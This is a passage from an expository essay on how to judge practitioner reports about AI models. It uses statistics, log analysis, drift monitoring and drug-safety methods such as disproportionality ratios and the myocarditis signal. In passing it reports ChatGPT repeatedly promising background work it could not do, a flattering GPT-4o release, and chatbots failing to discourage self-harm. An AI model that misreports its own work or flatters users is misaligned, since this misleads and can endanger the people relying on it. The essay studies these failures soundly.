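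Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, respondents gave a median of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive dashboard that their project doesn't much need.

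Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

### How many tries one tester needs

A tester with perfect judgement would still have to deal with chance. Suppose the old version of a model succeeds on 60% of someone's tasks and the new version on 70%, which is a large improvement. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it, again at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks this takes. If the tester gives each version a separate set of tasks, it becomes:

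n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The term in square brackets is the variation due to luck. With rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353.

The tester needs about 350 tries on each version, or 700 in all. At ten a day, that takes 70 working days, and the developer may have released another model by then. Someone who tries each version only 20 times has about a 10% chance of getting a statistically significant result and about a 20% chance of seeing the worse version score higher.

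A developer can run 700 tasks in an afternoon, and needs fewer if both versions are given the same tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails, because the rest don't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each should win about half of the counted tasks. Suppose the new version alone passes 15% of all tasks and the old version alone passes 5%. The difference is still ten percentage points, but about 150 tasks are now enough to detect it. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could confidently identify falls in accuracy as small as 0.3% on standard benchmarks.

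Repeating a task is no substitute for adding new ones. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. Someone who runs a favourite task 350 times will learn its success rate very precisely but little about the rest of their work.

It takes fewer trials to support a report of a completely new ability. If the old version succeeded on a task at most 1% of the time, an unchanged model would succeed twice in a row at most 0.01% of the time. Two checked successes in a row would then be strong evidence of a change. However, the tester has to know that the old version almost always failed, and one or two remembered failures can't establish that.

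### Why a crowd may not help

One try each from 350 people can replace 350 tries by one person only if the people's errors are independent. People who read the same posts, use the same harness or share the same hopes for a new release tend to make the same mistakes. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of correlation with Kish's design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites it as a reason not to treat related answers as separate evidence.

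Suppose the errors of any two reporters have a correlation of r, and a single report has a variance of σ². The average of n reports then has a variance of (σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]. If r is zero, the square brackets equal one and the variance keeps shrinking as more people report. Otherwise the brackets grow along with the crowd. The n reporters are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

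effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,000 reporters and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of reporters is 1,000 ÷ 50.95, or about 20. The table gives the effective number for other groups.

| Reporters | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

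The effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however many people report. Reports from a crowd of any size would match 350 independent tries only if the correlation between them were below about 0.003. The forecasts in METR's original trial show how little a larger group helps when its members share an error. The 88 experts' forecasts were, on average, even further from the truth than those of the 16 programmers.

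The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, and the real figure will differ between groups and subjects. If users overrate every model by the same amount, that shared error cancels out when an analyst compares one month's average with the next. Excitement about a new model doesn't cancel out, because it begins when the model is released. The formula applies only to averages, so it doesn't weaken a single report of a fault that an engineer can reproduce.

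### Reading the logs

Developers who can study conversations directly don't need to ask users what happened. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic does this without having staff read the conversations. A language model extracts a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

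To protect privacy, the models leave out personal details, and Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes summaries that still contain private information. The researchers found no private data in the groups that Clio produced from a sample of 5,000 conversations. But Clio doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how to extract private information from its results.

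Clio can reveal patterns that no user could report. It once grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they led investigators to a network of automated accounts producing spam. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer desktop, analysts used Clio to look for harms that testers had not predicted. Clio, like practitioner reports, can therefore reveal things that nobody thought to test.

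OpenAI has searched its logs for the model's mistakes. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether something ChatGPT did had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to finish some work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended almost every message with the same unnecessary question, eight times in a row.

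Users appeared not to have noticed some of the faults, which is a serious challenge to practitioner reports. But Sheahan doesn't say how many faults went unnoticed, and in most of the published examples the user had complained or was visibly frustrated. One exception, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", was a possible scam in which a user asked for help with emotional messages begging someone for money. The judges flagged the conversation only because they mistook the distress in the messages for the user's own.

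The method is also likely to miss faults that people enjoy. Many people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 liked it, so their mood would have given the judges little reason to look for a problem. Sheahan still needed users' public comments to check the method. For example, the judges found that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o, and Sheahan takes this as a sign that the judges work because people on social media had called GPT-5 less warm.

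### Rerunning fixed tests

The logs can change because the users or their tasks have changed. To rule this out, a monitor can give a model the same tasks repeatedly. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a commercial service that does this for 25 models. The service runs seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, along with daily tests of reasoning and tool use. That makes 294 coding attempts a day for each model, so even small changes in its performance on those seven tasks should show up quickly.

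The scores still vary by chance, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when a fall is real. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this to the problem of detecting a change quickly without too many false alarms, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s. One of the oldest solutions, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up small shortfalls until the total is larger than chance is likely to produce.

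Suppose a model normally scores 70% on a daily test. The monitor allows two points for ordinary variation, so only a score below 68 counts as a shortfall. Each day it subtracts the score from 68 and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a good week can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total passes 8. In this invented series, the model gets worse after day 5.

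| Day | Score | 68 minus score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 69 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 65 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 72 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 66 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 65 | +3 | 5 |
| 8 | 67 | +1 | 6 |
| 9 | 65 | +3 | 9 (alarm) |

No score after the change is lower than the 65 on day 3, which was due to chance. A simple alarm for any score of 65 or less would therefore have given a false alarm on day 3. CUSUM raises no alarm for that day, because the next day's score cancels it, but it does raise one after four mediocre days in a row. The total last left zero on day 6, which also gives a rough date for the change. With a threshold of 4, the alarm would have come on day 7, but then a single score of 63 would be enough to set it off.

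AI Stupid Level uses the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM that compares each day's score with the average so far rather than a fixed target. The test needs ten days of results before it can raise an alarm. On 8 November 2026, none of the site's 75 detectors, three for each model, had gone off. A separate hourly check looks for sudden collapses. When the company inserted 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 into past data, this check caught all of them with a median delay of four hours, which few practitioner reports could match.

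A cheaper check can show whether a model has changed at all. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and some providers let customers see the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 models from ten providers and watched for shifts in the probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. No provider confirmed any of them. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't answer.

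Hourly checks of this kind cost about $0.14 a year for each model, compared with $332 for rerunning a set of 100 algebra questions. Cost matters because an earlier volunteer project, which reran a benchmark on five models four times a day, closed after 40 days at $5 a day. The cheaper method works only on models that return the probabilities, which were 23% of those that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. A shift also doesn't show what changed, or whether the model became better or worse. Still, someone faced with many complaints about a model could use the method to find out whether the model itself had changed that week.

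### What the instruments leave out

METR, whose trial gives the sceptics their best evidence, describes reports in its survey as a flawed complement to other methods, each of which has blind spots of its own. Benchmarks can overstate what a model achieves in real work. Trials are expensive, and become more so as doing tasks without AI takes longer by comparison. Usage data cover a huge range of work but are hard to interpret, because people choose when to use AI and what for.

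Usage data also belong to the developers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing them, even when publication would be in the public interest. Companies also decide when to announce test results. Mogensen and Stockton explain in *Beyond benchmarks* that Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that a company could keep a much stronger model to itself while the public sees only modest progress. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal scores regularly, perhaps every three months, and also wants to know what share of their code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI.

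It's not clear how to make companies share such figures. An independent body could publish averages for the whole industry, but Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that readers would guess which figures belonged to which company. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, but Cotra doubts that a small staff could interpret them quickly or raise a convincing alarm. Until companies disclose more, outsiders will have to rely on public tests and whatever users choose to tell them. Practitioner reports are weaker evidence than a full set of logs, but users can publish them without a developer's permission.

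Even someone with all the logs would often not know whether the work succeeded. A log of the bookkeeping session in January 2026 would show Claude producing a set of accounts, but Moriarity had to compare the closing balance with the money in the bank to know whether they were right. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The judges could identify the mistake because the user ran the macro, lost the data and came back to complain. If the user had closed the window instead, the log would have ended with a plausible piece of code. Clio could also miss a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

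Scheduled tests avoid this problem because their designers know the right answers, but the tests cover only the tasks and conditions the designers chose. A test made up of seven coding problems doesn't measure how well a model handles medical notes or tax returns. Tests that call the model directly also bypass the harness, where the Claude Code faults were. A daily test of the whole product could have caught the bug in idle sessions, but only if it left a session idle for more than an hour and then resumed it.

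## The drug-safety view that reports raise questions and do not answer them

Users' complaints can suggest what a test should include. Drug regulators have worked this way for more than sixty years, treating a report as a reason to investigate and looking for the answer in other evidence.

Modern drug-safety reporting began with thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960. In December 1961 the obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of babies born to women who had taken it had severe abnormalities, against a usual rate of about 1.5%. He asked whether other readers had seen the same. McBride knew the usual rate and roughly how many mothers had taken the drug, so he could make a comparison that few posts about AI include.

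### Three systems that wait for reports

The UK started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 in response to thalidomide. At first only doctors and dentists could report, but patients have been able to since 2005. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency now runs the scheme, mostly online. People can report a harm if they only suspect that a medicine caused it. The agency asks for reports of every suspected reaction to new medicines, which carry a black triangle on the leaflet, and mainly of serious reactions to older ones. This is spontaneous reporting, which relies on people to send in reports instead of actively collecting them.

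The US equivalent for vaccines, VAERS (the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System), has operated since 1990. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) manage it. Anyone can report an adverse event, whether or not the vaccine caused it, and the law requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain events, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. CDC's *About VAERS and the Collected Data* lists national coverage and speed as the system's strengths, and warns that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or coincidental. Governments can also change how many reports arrive. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) covers an October 2026 plan to reimburse US doctors who report suspected side effects.

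FDA's reports on medicines form a much larger collection. Since 11 March 2026 the public has been able to search them on the dashboard of the new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing FDA's separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32,815,201 reports on the dashboard the day it opened. About 49% came from health professionals, a category that includes manufacturers' reports, and 48% from consumers. Nearly 9% involved a death, and 38.5% did not give the patient's age. Humira, a drug for arthritis and similar diseases, had the most reports of any product (662,612), partly because many people take it and it has been on sale for a long time.

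FDA warns dashboard users that the reports include duplicates and unverified accounts and can't be used to calculate how often an event occurs. Fiscus points out in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the dashboard shows less of each reporter's account than CDC's older public database of vaccine reports, which is still running. A reporting system for AI would need those fuller accounts, since the engineers who found the Claude Code bug relied on specific examples they could reproduce.

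### Comparing reports with other reports

All three systems lack a denominator, the total number of users or uses, so an analyst can't tell whether 40 reports are many or few. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing the share of one product's reports that concern an event with the same share for other products.

Suppose a public system holds 5,000 reports about AI models, 800 of them about model A. Of those 800, 40 describe deleted files. Among the 4,200 reports on all other models, 60 do. An analyst would put the counts in a two-by-two table:

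| | Deleted files | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (a) | 760 (b) | 800 |
| All other models | 60 (c) | 4,140 (d) | 4,200 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 5% ÷ 1.43% = 3.5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds, which are the reports of deleted files divided by the reports of everything else:

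ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (40 × 4,140) ÷ (760 × 60) ≈ 3.6

The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small part of the reports. To judge whether luck could explain the result, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ROR, using a formula set out in *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS*:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For model A, the interval runs from 2.4 to 5.5. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from an even spread, is about 44. One threshold in *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* is a PRR of at least three with a chi-squared of at least four, and the reports of deleted files for model A easily meet it.

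Ratios become unstable when they rest on few reports. Suppose five of the 5,000 reports concern a little-used model, and one of the five is about deleted files. If deleted files were spread evenly, the expected number for that model would be 5 × 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1. A single report is therefore ten times the expected number. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* gives a simple correction, which adds half a report to both figures:

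shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |

The extra half acts as a small amount of earlier evidence that nothing unusual is going on. It outweighs most of the evidence in one report and hardly affects a hundred. For model A, with 40 reports against an expected 16, it lowers the ratio only from 2.5 to 2.45. (That ratio starts below the PRR of 3.5 because the expected figure includes model A's own reports.)

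Bayesian methods also combine new data with a prior expectation. FDA's version, called empirical Bayes, sets the strength of that expectation from how ratios vary across the whole database. Analysts usually raise an alarm only if the lower end of the plausible range passes a threshold, such as two. They screen thousands of pairs of products and events, and without shrinkage toward the prior, many single reports would set off alarms. The drawback is that a real but rare effect has to produce more reports before anyone looks at it.

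### What a ratio of 3.5 means

Deleted files make up an unusually large share of reports about model A, but that share does not measure the risk that model A will delete someone's files. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that spontaneous reports contain no information about people who used the product without trouble, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. Suppose model A has one million users and the other models have 1.5 million between them. Both groups then send 40 reports of deleted files per million users. The share is higher for model A only because its users report fewer other problems, 760 per million users compared with 2,760.

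The method can also miss a real decline. If an update made model A twice as bad in every way, the system might receive 80 reports of deleted files out of 1,600. The share would still be 5% and the PRR still 3.5. Many users experienced the Claude Code faults as a general decline. A PRR could have shown it only if analysts had separated complaints such as forgetfulness from the rest.

The PRR depends on the comparison group. Suppose model A is a coding agent with access to people's files, and 50 of the 60 deleted-file reports about other models concern rival coding agents, which have 1,000 reports in all. Compared with those rivals alone, model A has a PRR of 1, because deleted files account for 5% of reports in both groups. Compared with the remaining models, mostly chatbots that can't access files, it has a PRR of 16, because only 10 of their 3,200 reports concern deleted files. Someone choosing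 a coding agent needs the first figure, and someone asking whether coding agents as a class delete files needs the second. Drug analysts face the same choice, which is why the resmetirom analysis restricts some of its comparisons to patients with the same illness.

Duplicates can undo the result. If 30 of the 40 reports about model A turned out to be copies of one story, 10 of 770 would remain and the PRR would fall to 0.9.

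Even specialists overstate what these ratios show. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the ratios are useful for quickly detecting rare, unpredictable reactions, especially when experts also read the individual reports. But several published analyses contain "spin", because they infer a cause, calculate how common a reaction is or rank drugs by risk. In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a 14-item checklist for such publications, described in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. The checklist covers how to report an analysis but not how to carry one out.

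### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

The best-known recent signal concerned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. About 22,000 people received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in its main trial. Later research estimated about 2.7 extra cases per 100,000 people vaccinated, which works out to less than one extra case in the trial. A risk that small could become visible only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

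Israel vaccinated its population early, and in the first months of 2021 doctors there noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men shortly after the second dose. In May, a group advising the CDC noted a similar pattern in American reports. The CDC knew how many doses people of each age and sex had received, so its staff could compare the reports with the number of cases normally expected among that many young men over the same period, and they found far more than expected. On 25 June 2021, the FDA added a warning to the Pfizer and Moderna mRNA vaccines.

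In *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, published in January 2022, Oster and colleagues reviewed 1,991 reports of myocarditis in VAERS and found that 1,626 met the medical definition. The patients had a median age of 21, and 82% were male. The highest reporting rate was in boys aged 16 and 17, at about 106 reports per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine. These figures left out unreported cases and had no unvaccinated comparison group.

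Health records filled that gap. *Safety of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Setting* (Barda et al., August 2021) matched about 880,000 vaccinated members of Israel's largest health insurer with similar people who had not yet had the vaccine. Myocarditis was about three times as common in the vaccinated group, which gives the estimate of 2.7 extra cases per 100,000. In a separate comparison, infection led to about 11 extra cases per 100,000. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* (Karlstad et al., 2022) used national registers covering 23 million people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Among men aged 16 to 24, it found four to seven extra cases per 100,000 after a second Pfizer dose and nine to 28 after a second Moderna dose. The early reports had pointed to the right group of people, but the records were needed to show how large the risk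 was and that it differed between the vaccines.

The statistical screening that should have caught such a signal performed much worse. In *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris attributes the failure to masking. The FDA compared each vaccine with the whole database, which COVID-19 vaccines soon dominated. Reports of myocarditis after the Pfizer vaccine therefore raised the baseline for Moderna's, and vice versa. In VAERS data up to 1 October 2021, Moderna's PRR for myocarditis was 1.2 with the Pfizer reports included and 5.0 without them. Comparing model A only with other coding agents would similarly hide a fault they all share.

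FDA officials received warnings about the problem in 2021, according to a *BMJ* investigation summarised in StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken, Then Silenced Doctor* (2026). CDC had planned to calculate PRRs as a second check but did not do so until 2022. For 13 weeks that year, its calculations flagged heart inflammation, facial paralysis and ringing in the ears every time, while FDA's method flagged none of them. In an internal email from October 2023, published by Senator Ron Johnson's office, the official Narayan Nair acknowledged that COVID-19 reports in the comparison group could push the scores towards showing no effect.

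Critics disagree about how much this matters. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, objects that the journal has amplified an old anti-vaccine story. Petousis-Harris considers the concerns legitimate but notes that other analyses of VAERS, and other safety systems, identified myocarditis during 2021. People who read the reports and compared their numbers with expected numbers found it without the algorithm.

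CDC's 13 weeks of alarms also don't show that PRRs were the better method. Fung (2026), in *When statistical models fail*, points out that PRRs raised alarms almost everywhere while FDA's method raised none, and thinks both were inadequate. The same statistical alarm had gone off for myocarditis, Bell's palsy (the most common form of sudden facial paralysis) and ringing in the ears. In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence on possible harms of the vaccines and concluded that mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis. It found that the evidence favoured rejecting a link for Bell's palsy and was too weak to decide either way for ringing in the ears.

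The answer can also become out of date. An opinion piece from CIDRAP (2026), an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, argues that officials investigated the myocarditis signal and acted on it, and that the risk is no longer detectable with the vaccines now in use.

### How often signals hold up

Myocarditis became well known because investigators confirmed it, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. FDA's quarterly lists are a better one. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency publishes the possible signals its staff have newly identified in reports on medicines every three months, before anyone knows whether the medicine caused the problem. After evaluating a signal, FDA may conclude that the drug is not associated with the risk. If the drug may be associated with it, FDA can require a label change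 or a risk management plan, gather more data, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn.

In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals identified from the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System* (2022), Dhodapkar and colleagues followed 603 such signals from 2008 to 2019. Most of those that FDA had finished evaluating led to regulatory action, usually a change to the label. But the researchers found support in published research for only about a third of the actions that followed signals from 2014 and 2015, and found none in the public assessments from Sentinel, FDA's own system for studying drug safety in health records and insurance claims.

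The confirmation rate is therefore high if official action counts as confirmation, and low if only published evidence does. FDA may have had good unpublished evidence, and a label can reasonably mention an unproven risk. Both figures also make the statistical alarms look more reliable than they are, because FDA's staff had already discarded the ones they thought unconvincing.

No comparable record exists for complaints about AI. If companies listed the complaints under investigation before they knew the outcome, outsiders could count how many were never confirmed.

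### Where AI differs from a drug

Dai and colleagues use VAERS as a model for reporting on AI, with myocarditis as their example. A VAERS report can identify the vaccine's brand and batch, and a manufacturer can't change the formula overnight. But AI companies can change a product without changing its name, so waiting for more reports, which makes a drug signal clearer, can make an AI signal harder to see. For nearly two weeks in spring 2026, Claude Code had two separate problems at once, so a report that gave only the product's name could have been about either or neither. An analyst who added up a year of reports on GPT-4o would combine the sycophantic version, which lasted only a few days, with several others, and the share of complaints about flattery would shrink.

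Pharmacies, hospitals and insurers also record who received which drug, so investigators can check those records when reports raise a question. Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland (2025), in *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management*, describe how reports can prompt a targeted search of health records and insurance claims. They work for health-data and clinical-research companies and have an interest in recommending this, but the Nordic myocarditis study shows that such searches can succeed. AI developers have detailed records of use, but outsiders have no equivalent of the Nordic registers. Gavin and colleagues also warn that one source of data may show who took a drug or what happened to them, but not both in full, and logs of AI conversations have the same weakness.

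Drug-safety systems such as the Yellow Card scheme collect reports of harm, not benefit, because trials have already measured the benefit. Practitioners report successes with AI as readily as failures, and an analyst may want to detect gains in ability. But putting both kinds of report into one table would distort the ratios. If enthusiasts sent 800 reports of successes with model A, the 40 reports of deleted files would fall from 5% of model A's total to 2.5%, and the PRR from 3.5 to 1.75, even though model A was deleting just as many files. An analyst would have to count successes and failures separately, and would still not know how many people had tried the same task and failed without reporting it.

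Investigators of AI reports have a large advantage over drug-safety investigators because they can often replay a task, running it again under recorded conditions on old and new versions of the system. Doctors sometimes stop a drug and restart it to see whether a reaction returns, but this can be dangerous, and nobody can undo a vaccination. Suppose five of the people who lost files to model A sent their exact instructions and a copy of the folder. An engineer could run each task 100 times on model A, on its predecessor and on a rival. If model A deleted files in 30% of runs and the others in 2%, the engineer would have measured in an afternoon the chance of deletion per run on those five tasks, which no reporting ratio could show. The replay would not show how often people give the model tasks like them.

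Replay is most useful for reports of new abilities. One case of myocarditis after a vaccination proves little, because some people develop it without being vaccinated. With AI, testers can rerun a task on the old model to establish that it almost always failed, which they can't do from memory. A few successes by the new model are then convincing. Some claims can be checked without the model, as when curl's maintainers check a reported vulnerability against the code.

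Rare faults are harder to reproduce. If a model deletes files once in 1,000 runs of a task, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The old version may no longer be available, and many users can't share the files that caused the fault. Some harms also depend on the person as much as on the model. An engineer who replays a conversation with ChatGPT can't recreate the weeks in which someone's relative came to believe its answers. Someone investigating such reports is in much the same position as a drug regulator, but lacks the health records that settled the question of myocarditis.

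## Missing reports and unknown numbers of users

An engineer can replay a task only after someone has reported it, and most people who have a problem tell nobody. Reports can still be a useful signal. If 94% of events always go unreported, the number of reports will still double when events become twice as common. Reports become less reliable when people's willingness to report changes over time or differs between the groups an analyst wants to compare.

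### How many reports go missing

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. Researchers in those studies searched intensively for drug reactions, and Hazell and Shakir calculated the share that had never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

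That range is as much of a problem as the median. An analyst who has 60 reports and assumes that 6% of events are reported will estimate 1,000 events. If the reporting rate is actually 18%, the true number is about 330, and if it is 2%, the true number is 3,000. The analyst also can't rely on people to report the most serious events. In general practice studies that separated out the more serious reactions, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for those reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%.

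In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies to find out why reactions go unreported. The most common reason, which appeared in 86% of the studies, was ignorance of what to report and how, including the belief that only serious reactions count. Lethargy, meaning lack of time or interest, appeared in 85%. In 45% of the studies, some professionals feared looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion, and in 34% some thought it nearly impossible to be sure that a drug was to blame. These percentages are shares of studies, not of people. On average, about a third of the people questioned gave either of the two most common reasons. Little had changed since the team's previous review in 2009. None of the 65 studies described the people who hadn't answered its questions.

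Users can reasonably doubt what caused a failure. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients were taking it, attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of the five patients had been taking a placebo. Someone whose AI agent ruins a spreadsheet may similarly not know whether the fault lies in the model, the harness or the instructions, and people who wait until they are sure will rarely report anything.

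*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of attempts to increase reporting. In five trials, a training session combined with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.9 times and the reviewers have low confidence in the evidence. One study doubled the number by adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital's discharge form. The evidence on payments, emails and links in electronic records was too weak to show whether they work. None of the studies counted false reports, but reports in which the drug very likely caused the reaction increased about 2.5-fold in the training trials, so the extra reports were not all false.

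If a training campaign triples reporting, an unchanged drug will appear three times as dangerous to an analyst who doesn't know about the campaign. The effect on reporting also fades, as García-Abeijon and colleagues note, and the drug will then seem to become safer.

### Silence among AI users

Many AI products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which take less effort to use than a drug-safety form, but few people press them. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, examined 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant, from users who had agreed to share their data. They found 65 dislikes, along with 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones and 1,142 other signs of dissatisfaction, such as moving on before there was time to read the answer. If each of those signs marked a real failure, the dislike button missed 99.6% of failures. People also repeat requests when nothing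 has gone wrong, but if only a tenth of the signs marked real failures, the button still missed about 96%.

Users in the same sample complained to the assistant 199 times, three times as often as they pressed the button. They may feel that they have made a report, but only the developer can read these complaints.

Professionals don't give feedback much more often. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 software developers who used an AI coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of its 36,000 answers (0.6%), including answers they liked. Writing a report takes more effort than clicking a rating, so an even smaller share of failures probably leads to a practitioner report.

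Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may also miss the worst cases. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) studied how people tried to report problems in imaginary situations. People readily used the buttons for an unhelpful answer, but when the answer seemed harmful or the problem seemed technical, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they saw the buttons as a simple vote. Menus that offered both "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation" gave them another choice to make. A developer who reads only the button data could therefore underestimate serious problems more than trivial ones.

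### One count, several explanations

Suppose a fault causes 1,000 bad events in a month and people report 6% of them. The table shows what could happen the next month.

| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| More events | 1,500 | 6% | 90 |
| More willingness to report | 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| More events, less willingness | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |

An analyst who sees reports rise from 60 to 90 can't tell whether the second or third row applies. The fourth row is worse, because events have risen by half but the number of reports hasn't changed. Even a known rise to 1,500 events could reflect 50% more users, so the analyst also needs to know the number of users.

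Willingness to report does change on this scale. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes a rise in reports to the European Medicines Agency's database after legal changes that took effect in 2012. Most of the increase seems to have come from patients and other members of the public reporting reactions that weren't serious.

For AI, accounting for the amount of use can reverse the conclusion. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looks at conversations in which Americans sought help from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimates how often the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. Combining OpenAI's published figures with estimates of user numbers gives 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two-thirds. But the number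 of these conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%.

These figures are rough. OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. They estimated only a 59% probability that exposure was growing while the risk per conversation fell. The estimate also depended on OpenAI's decision to publish its figures. Google, whose Gemini had the second-largest share of users, had released no comparable figure.

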